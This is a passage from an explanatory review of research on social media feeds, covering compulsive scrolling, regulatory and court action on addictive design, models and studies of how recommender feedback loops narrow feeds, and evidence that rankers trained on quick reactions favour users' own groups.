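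The clearest evidence for the interface's role comes from short dramas, which are serials cut into episodes of about a minute. The next episode is the next part of the story, so personalised ranking has little effect on whether a viewer keeps going. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied an American platform where viewers pay for episodes by topping up their accounts. The price depends on how much they buy at once, so he could infer from their purchases how much they had planned to watch. They watched 23 more episodes than they intended, or 82%, and overspent by $5.51. In the 2026 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), Bao estimates that temptation reaches 11.2 minutes ahead on average. That is much longer than an episode, so each new episode renews the temptation before the last one has worn off. Cliffhangers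 presumably also keep people watching, and paying viewers are probably keener than most.

Bao's estimate is relevant to how long people should have to wait before overriding a time limit. Some participants in the 2020 experiment could override their limits only after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. If temptation affects decisions about social media as far ahead as it does for short dramas, only the 20-minute delay would be long enough for people to decide without its influence. Shorter interruptions can still help some users. In a week-long field study of 104 people, *Can't Stop* (2026) compared a plain pop-up with visual effects and vibrations that gradually intensified. The pop-up got people to stop fastest, and those with low self-control benefited most, but it quickly stopped working once they ignored it.

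A ranker can also undo an attempt to reduce use. In spring 2022, the Chinese app that Luo and colleagues studied ran a campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised the scores of these videos for a randomly chosen tenth of users until each had received one. The campaign increased treated users' late-night use by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Their reactions to the reminders revealed this interest, and the system began to recommend more of them. Treated and untreated users had the same interface, so the extra use must have come from what the feed showed. The same process could work for other subjects. For example, a warning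 about anti-migrant videos might reveal which of its viewers are interested in them.

### Addiction or habit

Economists call something addictive if using it now makes people want to use it more later, and if they keep using it more than they had planned. The 2020 experiment found addiction by this definition. Psychiatrists set a stricter standard, and the DSM-5, the main diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, does not recognise social media addiction. The only behavioural addiction it recognises is gambling disorder, in which people struggle to control their gambling and persist despite harmful consequences.

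Researchers often use questionnaires based on six components of addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), tolerance (needing more for the same effect), mood modification, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. In the 2020 experiment, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience classed as moderate addiction, and 41% had at least one classed as severe. Meeting part of the test is too common to be a sign of illness. For example, one question asked about checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% did often or always.

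The main alternative explanation to addiction is habit, an action that a cue sets off automatically after enough repetition, as when someone reaches for Instagram at every bus stop. People can have a habit they dislike without craving, tolerance or withdrawal. The lasting effect of the $2.50 payments fits either explanation, because both predict that using the apps less now reduces later use.

Withdrawal is a better test, but the evidence is mixed. People whom Allcott and his co-authors paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, though a few bad days at the start would not have shown up in a survey three weeks later. The people who gave up Douyin entirely for four weeks reported worse mental health. That could be withdrawal, or they may have missed the entertainment and their friends.

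Interviews support both the loss-of-control account and the habit account. A participant in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) described knowing that a session had gone on too long: "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it". Another kept scrolling with a deadline approaching. Both cases sound like a loss of control. Other participants noticed only afterwards how much time had passed, which sounds more like habit.

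Time spent on a feed is a poor guide to who uses it compulsively, because some people watch for hours and are happy with that. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and obtained usage data from 107 of them. The users whose answers suggested addiction watched more and kept returning throughout the day. But software for identifying them from usage data alone scored only about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

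Strong evidence shows that many people lose some control over their scrolling, but there is little good evidence that most of them are ill. "Addiction" is a more plausible description of the minority who lose hours a day. Their trouble may also have causes outside the app, such as loneliness, in which case removing autoplay would only partly help.

### The legal cases

Regulators and courts have acted without waiting for a diagnosis. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the Commission's finding that endless scroll could push users into "autopilot mode" by rewarding them with new content. According to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the findings also covered autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender,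 and suggested that TikTok must redesign these features instead of relying on optional controls. The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

On 10 July, the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, saying that their design encouraged addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). It wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, and the fine could reach $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). Companies can contest preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final ruling. On 6 November, the EU told TikTok to change its feed because of a "rabbit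 hole effect" (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

New York's SAFE for Kids Act also targets the ranker. It prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent.

In the United States, *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.* was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. The plaintiff, a young woman, says she became addicted to the defendants' platforms as a child. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

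Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube had also appealed by 15 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

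## How feeds narrow, and how narrow real feeds are

A feed can narrow sharply without any change in the user's tastes, because the feedback loop compounds small differences in click rates. Suppose a user clicks on 12% of the posts they see about crimes by migrants and 10% of those about football, and the feed starts out evenly split between the two. After each round, such as a day's scrolling, the system gives each topic a share of the next feed equal to its share of the clicks. In a first round of 100 posts, the user clicks on six of the 50 about crime and five of the 50 about football, so crime fills 6 ÷ 11, or 55%, of the second round.

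Every round multiplies A's odds by 0.12 ÷ 0.10, or 1.2:

A's odds after n rounds = 1.2ⁿ

A's share of the feed = 1.2ⁿ ÷ (1.2ⁿ + 1)

After 10 rounds the odds are 6.2 to 1, and A fills 86% of the feed. After 20 rounds they are 38 to 1, and A fills 97%. The user still likes football almost as much as crime stories but sees hardly any football. The company gains very little, as clicks per 100 posts rise from 11 to just under 12.

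Exploratory posts limit the narrowing. If the system always picks 10% of posts evenly from both topics, whatever the user has clicked, the rule becomes:

A's next share = 0.9 × (A's share of clicks) + 0.1 × 0.5

| Rounds | A's share, no exploration | 10% exploratory posts | 20% exploratory posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 66% | 62% |
| 10 | 86% | 73% | 65% |
| 20 | 97% | 77% | 66% |
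| Long run | 100% | 77% | 66% |

With 10% exploration, football keeps 23% of the feed. Exploration directly supplies only 5%, and the rest comes from the user's clicks on football, which the user could not make if football had disappeared from the feed.

The example leaves out boredom, which also slows the loop. If the user's click rate on crime stories fell to 10% once those stories filled 70% of the feed, A's share would stop growing at that point. The loop narrows the range of subjects but not necessarily the range of opinions, since some of the posts about crimes by migrants might be debunking rumours.

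### When tastes drift as well

If people come to like whatever the feed shows them, exploration may not be enough to keep it from narrowing. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled users whose interest in a category of posts shifts a little each time they see it, for instance rising if they click and falling if they ignore the post. They proved that, under mild conditions, interest in any category the system keeps showing eventually becomes extreme, whether liking or dislike. This happens even if the system picks posts at random, though much more slowly.

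In their simulations, a recommender given the user's exact interests narrowed the feed faster than multi-armed bandits, which had to learn those interests by trial and error. Random exploration usually slowed the narrowing but could speed it up by helping the system find the categories in which interest grew fastest. Their main remedy was a constantly growing supply of new items, so that the system never has to keep showing the same items. But an item in their model can be a whole category, so a hundred new videos that all call migrants criminals would not add much variety.

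Jiang and colleagues treated categories as independent, so a user's reaction to one post gave no information about similar posts. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook dropped that assumption in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). They used matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each post as a vector. The system scores how well the two vectors match and converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the post. A score of zero means a 50% chance, and posts with higher scores are more likely to appear in the feed. After each reaction, the system adjusts the user's vector but keeps the posts' vectors fixed.

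The key assumption is that users drift. They like posts with positive scores a little more often than the system predicts, and posts with negative scores a little less often:

actual chance − predicted chance = γ × α × r(score)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The factor α is the gap between the prediction and certainty, and it keeps the result between 0% and 100%. The drift function r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²) is largest for mild preferences and shrinks toward zero for strong ones, because people with firm opinions have little room left to shift.

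If a post has a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67% chance that the user will like it. For a user with a γ of 0.2, the drift is 0.2 × 0.33 × 1.0, or about 0.07, so the user actually likes such posts 73% of the time. Because this is more often than predicted, the system raises the score. The user's actual chance of liking such posts is then higher than the new prediction too, so the system raises the score again. For a post with a score of −0.7, the prediction is 33% and the actual chance is 27%, so the system keeps lowering the score.

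Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the user's vector grows at every step if the user starts with some preference, however weak, is at all impressionable, and can be offered posts that vary along every dimension the system tracks. Only a user with no preferences stays in balance. Slower learning doesn't remove the effect. They left the speed of the growth as an open question. The result depends on the assumed drift, which they did not measure in real people. If users tired of a subject or reacted against it, their preferences could weaken instead.

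They then simulated a system in which 1% of items were problematic and the user was inclined to like them. The user's chance of seeing these items kept rising, even when only 0.1% of items were problematic. Acceptable items that resembled the problematic ones acted as a "bridge" because they revealed the user's interest and so led the system to the rare items. By the same logic, a platform could remove nine in ten posts that abuse a minority and still guide interested users to the rest.

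Their remedies change each user's feed. One is to update the user's vector by smaller amounts as time passes, or to change its largest numbers most slowly. In simulations this kept feeds more varied. Another is to lower the scores of a type of content for people who already see a lot of it. Facebook tested this on users who had seen a lot of borderline nudity, which its rules allowed. It made up more than 25% of the videos they saw in a week. For three weeks, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and compared them with another 37,000. The treated group saw progressively fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The experiment shows that a feed can become less repetitive without losing engagement. It is weak evidence that users' tastes drift, because lowering the scores would have reduced exposure even if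 tastes had stayed the same.

### How one-sided Facebook feeds were in 2020

Real feeds have been less one-sided than these models would suggest. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult US Facebook users in the summer of 2020. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored pages and groups by their audiences' politics. They counted sources at or below 0.4 as liberal and at or above 0.6 as conservative.

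The median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Like-minded sources supplied more than three-quarters of the content for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%. The heaviest users had similar feeds. So most people were not in a sealed echo chamber, but a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users is more than 45 million people.

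These figures are based on who posted something, not on what it said, so a conservative aunt's holiday photos count as like-minded content for her conservative nephew. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. The figures also come from an older kind of feed, built mainly from friends, groups and followed pages, so they don't measure how narrow a feed of strangers' videos is today.

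Nor do they show how much of the one-sidedness came from ranking, since people tend to befriend others like themselves. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate the effect of ranking in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*. Using aggregated data on 208 million American users, they compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with the news that did appear and the news people engaged with. They measured segregation on an index from 0, where liberals and conservatives see the same sources, to 1, where they share none. Segregation was high in the available news, higher in what people saw, and higher again in what they engaged with. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and it included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had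 labelled as misinformation.

Solomon Messing, who co-wrote a 2015 study of the same question while working at Facebook, disputes the ranker's part in this. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he points out that segregation rose after ranking when the researchers counted by website but not, on average, when they counted by individual link. Suppose conservatives share right-wing YouTube videos and liberals share left-wing ones. A count by website treats all of these as links to YouTube, so YouTube looks like a source both sides share. If the ranker moves YouTube links down, the remaining news comes from more partisan websites, and segregation seems to increase even if nobody sees a different mix of opinions.

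Messing's argument is convincing, because people read individual stories. González-Bailón and colleagues also warned that counting by website could substantially understate segregation. Counting by link gives much higher segregation both before and after ranking, so liberals and conservatives saw very different news, but ranking was not the main reason. After ranking, segregation rose slightly for links shared by users and pages but fell for links shared in groups, and these changes offset each other in the average. Messing adds that, in an experiment that switched some users to chronological feeds, ranked feeds showed less political content from like-minded sources than chronological feeds did.

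Both analyses start from the posts available to each user, which depend on the user's friends, pages and groups. Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, so neither analysis measures the full effect of its algorithms. If Facebook suggested an anti-immigrant group and the user joined, the group's posts would count as already available to that user.

### What YouTube recommends when nobody chooses

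Researchers have used automated accounts on YouTube to separate what the recommender offers from what people pick. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) chose 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 32 were mostly centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right video. Histories dominated by far-right content made up only about 1% of those sampled, so the researchers deliberately over-represented them among the 125.

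For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order. YouTube's recommender therefore had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices and followed fixed rules: one always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and compared the bots:

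user's preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive number means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to on its own. The number was positive for all three rules and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. After a burst of far-right videos, people also watched more partisan content than the bots did. The burst apparently marked a change in what they wanted rather than an overreaction by the recommender.

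The researchers also tested how fast YouTube responds to a change of taste by switching bots with a far-right history to a centrist viewer's videos. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adjust but made little difference to the sidebar. Narrowing on YouTube was therefore largely reversible, at least for someone who watched dozens of centrist videos.

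These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its recommender to reduce viewing of borderline content and misinformation. They cover only desktop viewing, and the bots compressed months of watching into a few days. More importantly, real people, unlike the bots, don't pick videos by a fixed rule. A far-right viewer can scan 30 suggestions and choose the most extreme one, so a recommender that is moderate on average can still keep supplying extreme videos to people who want them. A channel's position between left and right is also a poor guide to how it treats Muslims or Jews, so these results don't contradict the Nexus Project's test of antisemitic videos on Instagram.

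Other studies of YouTube broadly agree that its suggestions don't become much more extreme as people keep watching. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) analysed transcripts of recommended videos on gun control and the minimum wage, and found that extreme videos led to recommendations of slightly more moderate ones. It also cites an audit, run with 100,000 automated accounts, which reported that YouTube steered right-wing accounts towards extreme videos, but that extremity rose only slightly from one video to the next.

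### Changing the mix

Two large projects changed how one-sided people's recommendations were and measured the effects. Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users from September to December 2020, around the US presidential election. For half of them, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feed.

| Share of what participants saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
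|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Sources in between | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Posts classified as uncivil | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Posts containing slurs fell from 0.034% to 0.030% of views. At about 260 posts a day, that is a change from roughly one every 11 days to one every 13. So the average participant rarely saw an explicit slur in either feed, although people often express hostility to minorities without using slurs.

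People reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. In an ordinary feed, a ranker trained on those reactions would rank such posts higher again, so a platform would have to keep applying the change.

The experiment had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. It was large enough to rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is 2.4 points on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 points. But three months in an election season can't undo or reveal the effects of years on Facebook. For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and an increase might have had a larger effect. They also replaced much of it with posts from moderate sources, so participants did not see a lot of opposing opinion.

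Liu and colleagues tried both mixes in four experiments with 8,883 people, on a site they had built to resemble YouTube. They used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a menu of four. In the slanted version, three videos on each menu took the same side as the one just watched and one took the other side. The balanced version offered two from each side.

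The slanted menus changed what people watched. Compared with balanced menus, the share of liberal videos among those chosen was 6 percentage points higher for liberals and 12 points lower for conservatives. Random picking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so conservatives' choices shifted about as much as expected from the menus alone. With both slanted and balanced menus, both groups also picked their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance.

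In most comparisons, people given slanted menus ended up with much the same opinions as other participants. In one experiment, conservatives became slightly more conservative on the minimum wage, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the videos became increasingly extreme, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of one-sided videos that stayed equally extreme.

An average session lasted 23 minutes, so these experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing or about a small group of susceptible people. Their topics also matter, because someone who has long followed the argument over gun control may be harder to sway than someone who knows almost nothing about a minority except what appears in their feed. Liu and colleagues avoided topics such as white nationalism because of the ethical risks. There is less research on news about minorities. Areeb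 and colleagues cite a test on German articles about migration, in which recommender systems tended to favour articles that were negative about refugees. The test did not measure whether readers' beliefs changed.

### Whose choices narrow the feed

*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports that earlier studies of Facebook and Google Search gave individual choices a larger role than ranking. On Facebook, one of the most important choices is which news pages to follow. The economist Ro'ee Levy found that, within a person's feed, content from followed pages was more than twice as segregated by ideology as content from friends. Followed pages also supplied 41% of the news people saw there.

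Ranking also affects how much people see from the pages they follow. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets. Facebook showed subscribers fewer posts from an outlet on the other side than from one on their own. In an example from the American Economic Association, a liberal who followed Fox News would see fewer Fox posts than a liberal who followed MSNBC would see from MSNBC. Exposure to the other side's news made people less negative about the opposing party but didn't change their political opinions. Nyhan and colleagues found a different result, perhaps because Levy added opposing news, whereas much of the replacement content in Nyhan's study came from the political middle.

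People often follow news pages without deliberately choosing them. In *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) surveyed more than 3,000 American Facebook users in early 2025. Only 28% said that they typically searched for the news pages they followed. The other 72% followed pages because someone had shared a post or because Facebook had recommended the page. Seventy percent couldn't remember the last news page they had followed, and only 8% of those who thought they could were right. On average, people wanted their news to be less partisan than the pages they followed, by about the political distance between MSNBC and *The New York Times*.

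The researchers then tested whether people had chosen these pages deliberately. They showed one group of participants 12 outlets the participants didn't follow, along with outlets they did, and a button to follow or unfollow each. Although the list gave no new information about the outlets and nobody paid or urged participants to change anything, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one page. Another group got information about how reliable various outlets were, but no buttons. By the end of the experiment, that group had added an average of 0.09 pages per person, compared with 1.90 in the group with buttons.

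Across the groups that had buttons for easily changing which pages they followed, the share of followed pages from the other political side more than tripled. This suggests that people had not already been following the pages they wanted. The changes brought them closer to the mix they had asked for a week earlier, and were still in place four weeks later. Among participants whose browsing the researchers could track, following a page through the list more than doubled the chance of visiting that outlet's website over the month that followed.

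The list influenced the result, as only 6.3% of the group that got the buttons without extra information added any outlet that wasn't on it. The researchers had included outlets from across the political spectrum and left out unreliable ones, so a platform that filled it with the outlets that drew the most clicks might well get a different result. The participants were also older, better educated and more often Democrats than Americans in general, and all of them already followed some news pages.

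These findings make it hard to separate the user's choices from the algorithm's. If Facebook suggests a page, a user follows it without much thought, and the ranker then treats the follow as a sign of interest, the user and the algorithm have both helped to narrow the feed. On Facebook, users can reverse some of this narrowing by changing which pages they follow. That would do much less in a feed of strangers' videos, where the system relies mainly on how people react to each clip.

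## How quick reactions teach a ranker to favour a user's own group

Someone who values a Muslim friend's posts as much as anyone else's may still scroll past them slightly more often than past other people's. Snap decisions tend to show more prejudice than considered ones, and most reactions to a feed are snap decisions. A ranker trained on those reactions can learn a preference the user would disown, and so push the friend's posts down. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and tests it in online experiments and on Facebook. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the model of the impulsive and reflective selves, and the paper extends that model's distinction between impulses and considered wants to prejudice.

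### A discount on out-group posts

In the model, a post's value to the user, u, is how much the user would want it on reflection. The marker g is 1 if the post's author belongs to an out-group and 0 if the author belongs to the user's own group. The bias, b, is larger when people react quickly.

chance of engaging = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number x into a probability and gives 50% when x is zero. Suppose u is 1, and b is 0.1 for slow reactions and 0.5 for fast ones.

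| Author and reaction | Calculation | Chance of engaging |
|---|---|---|
| Own group, slow or fast | logistic(1) | 73% |
| Out-group, slow | logistic(0.9) | 71% |
| Out-group, fast | logistic(0.5) | 62% |

The user values all these posts equally, but a ranker that learns only from reactions would put the own-group post first. The gap between own-group and out-group posts is 2 percentage points if the ranker learns from slow reactions and 11 if it learns from fast ones. An out-group post would have to be worth twice as much to the user as the own-group post to draw as many quick reactions.

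The formula works as a model of bias only when u is positive. If u is −1, the chance of a quick reaction is 27% for an own-group post and 38% for an out-group post, so the same b favours the out-group. The model therefore can't describe how people treat posts they would rather not see, including posts they reply to in anger.

### From group averages to stereotypes

Agan and colleagues liken a ranker's predictions to stereotyping, because the ranker scores each new post by the average for posts of its kind. It can do this without being given anyone's race or religion, since language, location and other data often reveal them.

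Users' bias against some out-group posts can lead a ranker to rank all of them lower. Suppose users engage with 70% of travel photos, whoever posts them, but with only 50% of their Muslim friends' posts about Ramadan. If those friends post both kinds equally often and the ranker can't distinguish them, it predicts 60% engagement for both. It then ranks the friends' travel photos below other people's, even though users weren't biased against those photos.

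Bias can also spread from one user to another. Suppose half of users react to out-group posts at the fast rate of 62%, and the other half have no bias and react at 73%. A ranker that can't distinguish the two halves predicts about 68% for everyone, so even unbiased users see out-group posts lower in their feeds.

Sorting by predicted engagement can then turn a small difference in predictions into a consistent difference in ranking. Suppose a ranker predicts a 73% chance that a user will engage with a post from their own group, and a 71% chance for a post that differs only in its author's group. It will put the own-group post first every time.

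Biased data don't always produce a biased algorithm, however. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) analyses cases where prejudice affects which data exist. For example, police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search him. If they search members of a minority on weaker suspicion, fewer of those searches will find anything, and an algorithm trained on the results will be more lenient towards the minority. Similarly, if a feed's ranker shows only the most promising out-group posts, those posts will do better than a typical out-group post would, which could raise the ranker's predictions for the whole group. In the model of quick reactions, though, the reactions themselves are prejudiced, and this selection would only partly offset that prejudice.

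### Choosing films in a hurry

To test whether haste increases bias, Agan and colleagues asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list of 42 and promised them a link to watch one of the four. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and an invented recommender, such as "Amanda A." The recommenders' names signalled race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for some names over others.

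One group had 15 minutes and was told this was plenty. The other had five minutes, was warned that this was not much, and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds. On average, the rushed group finished in 3.8 minutes and the unrushed group in 5.7.

"Own group" meant the same race or the same gender. For a white man, only women with Black or Hispanic names counted as the out-group, so the results don't isolate the effect of race.

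Unrushed participants were about 1 percentage point more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group had recommended it, a difference that could be due to chance. For rushed participants the gap was about 3 points, on top of a rate of roughly 18% for films recommended by someone from another group. But a second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear preference for their own group whether or not they were rushed, although it was too small to rule out a gap of 2 points.

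The researchers then trained a separate recommendation algorithm on each set of choices, using data that included the films' ratings, the users' favourite genres, and the race and gender of users and recommenders. They tested each algorithm on participants whose choices were not in its training data.

| Training data | Own-group advantage in people's choices | Own-group advantage in the ranking |
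|---|---|---|
| First experiment, unrushed | about 1 point | about 1 place |
| First experiment, rushed | about 3 points | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment, unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| Second experiment, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

Agan and colleagues argue that the second experiment supports their theory because a recommender averages out the noise in individual choices, which exposes a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. But the white men showed no more bias when rushed, so it is hard to attribute the larger gap in the ranking to haste. The gap may instead reflect a chance pattern in the choices. A recommender that learns such a pattern applies it consistently to every user, which can make the gap in its rankings look statistically solid even if the pattern would disappear in a new sample.

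A third experiment tested how 757 rushed white men chose from a biased ranking. Half saw the films in random order and half in the order chosen by the recommender trained on the rushed white men. That recommender placed own-group films 8.3 places higher than the others, about as large an effect as a film being in the user's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in people's choices was under 1 point with the random order and about 4 points with the recommender's. Participants looked at only about 28 of the 42 films on average, so they often missed films low on the list. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty", because people see fewer out-group recommendations and are also less likely to choose the ones they see.

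New experiments may settle whether rushing matters. Agan (2025), in a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned two versions with 1,600 white men each, one with a five-minute rush and one with a one-minute rush. The researchers planned both because they did not know how fast people had to go before they chose automatically. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. In April 2026, the index EconPapers still listed the 2023 working paper by Agan and colleagues but no journal version.

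### Whose posts Facebook put first

Agan and colleagues provide evidence from a real platform in two audits of Facebook. Between March and October 2020, interviewers met 662 American users on Zoom and watched them scroll through the first 60 posts in their News Feed. Users rated each post that came from a person rather than a company, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewers noted each author's apparent race without telling the users.

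Posts by authors of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than posts by other authors that the user wanted to see just as much. By comparison, a post that the user rated one standard deviation higher ranked 1.69 places higher. Own-group posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked above out-group posts in the next quarter up. About 19% of own-group posts appeared in the first ten places, compared with 17% of out-group posts, a modest difference that affects anyone who stops after ten posts.

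The participants' average age was 27, and more than two-thirds were women. Reweighting the data to match the American population did not change the gap.

For 436 of these users, the interviewers also recorded the first 60 suggestions in People You May Know, Facebook's list of potential friends. The researchers then repeated both audits with about 200 people from Indian colleges, comparing Hindus and Muslims instead of racial groups. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show the margin of error.

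| Audit | Own-group advantage in News Feed | Own-group advantage in People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| US, by race | 1.19 places (0.78 to 1.60) | −0.24 places (−0.66 to 0.19) |
| India, by religion | 1.11 places (0.33 to 1.89) | 0.15 places (−0.53 to 0.83) |

News Feed favoured the user's own group in both countries, while the friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. The difference is clear in the American data. In India the ranges overlap, so the Indian audit alone is weak evidence that the two systems differ.

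Muslim users saw Hindus' posts lower in their feeds, and Hindu users saw Muslims' posts lower. Even an equal bias reduces a minority's reach more. If friendships in India mirrored the population, about 80% of a Muslim's friends would be Hindu and would see that person's posts ranked lower, compared with only about 20% of a Hindu's friends. The real difference is smaller because people tend to befriend members of their own group.

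### Whether speed explains the difference

Agan and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people use the two systems. In a survey, 300 Facebook users reported putting more thought into adding a suggested friend than into reacting to a post. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index of nine measures.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the systems differ in many other ways. One ranks posts and the other ranks people, and they probably rely on different data, such as mutual friends for the friend suggestions. Users also rated how much they wanted to see each post, but how *familiar* they were with each suggested friend. This difference in ratings probably doesn't explain the absence of bias in the friend suggestions, because own-group and out-group suggestions had almost the same average position in the US even before any adjustment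 for familiarity.

Close relationships could also explain some of the gap in News Feed. Facebook may favour posts by relatives, who usually share the user's race. The researchers asked 120 of the American users how they knew each author. Among authors who were not relatives, the own-group advantage was still 1.16 places. Users may still have had closer friendships with people of their own race and therefore reacted to them more. More than a third of the posts in the American audit were in Facebook groups, so some authors may have been strangers.

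Another objection is that users may have hidden their preferences from the interviewer out of politeness. They rated own-group and out-group posts almost identically, which could also mean that they had no conscious preference. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race. When interviewers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. To hide a preference, users would also have had to keep a running tally of their ratings for each group across 60 posts. These are good arguments against deliberate concealment, though someone could be a little more generous to out-group authors without keeping count.

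They also argue that politeness should have distorted the results for friend suggestions in the same way. This is less convincing, because people have little reason to be polite when they say how familiar someone looks.

The researchers also looked for a double penalty on Facebook. Own-group authors wrote 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds, and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had liked, reacted to or commented on. This rise fits the theory, but own-group authors also wrote 60% of all the posts by people in the American audit, almost exactly their share of the posts users had engaged with. Part of the rise may therefore come from which posts were included in each count.

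The audits are good evidence that News Feed favoured users' own groups in 2020 and that users' stated preferences don't explain this, but much weaker evidence that quick reactions were the cause. They also don't cover feeds of strangers' videos, where watching a clip may take even less thought than liking a friend's post.

### Correcting for haste

If quick reactions are the cause, a platform could correct for them without knowing anyone's race or religion. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, then training a model to predict where reactions understate that interest. If people click on a certain kind of post less often than their answers imply, the ranker would move all posts of that kind up the feed. The correction depends on accurate answers, so if users are merely being polite, the feed will show them posts they don't want.

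A platform could also compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Suppose users finish fewer videos from out-group friends than from other friends, but comment on both equally often. The mismatch would suggest that the viewing data contain a bias that people overcome when they stop to think. The platform could use the difference to estimate what users would choose with still more thought. But people can also think carefully about an insult, so giving more weight to deliberate behaviour may favour posts that start fights.

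### Posts by a minority and posts about it

The g in the model marks who wrote a post, not whom it is about. The interviewers recorded each author's apparent race or religion but not whether the posts attacked anyone. The audits therefore show that users saw less from other groups, but not whether they saw more hostility towards those groups.

A bias towards authors from the user's own group can raise or lower the number of hostile posts in a feed. If a Hindu user has a Hindu friend who calls Muslims invaders and a Muslim friend who posts about her daughter's graduation, the bias moves the attack up in the feed and the graduation down. But if the Muslim friend shares an attack on Muslims to condemn it, the same bias makes the user less likely to see that post.

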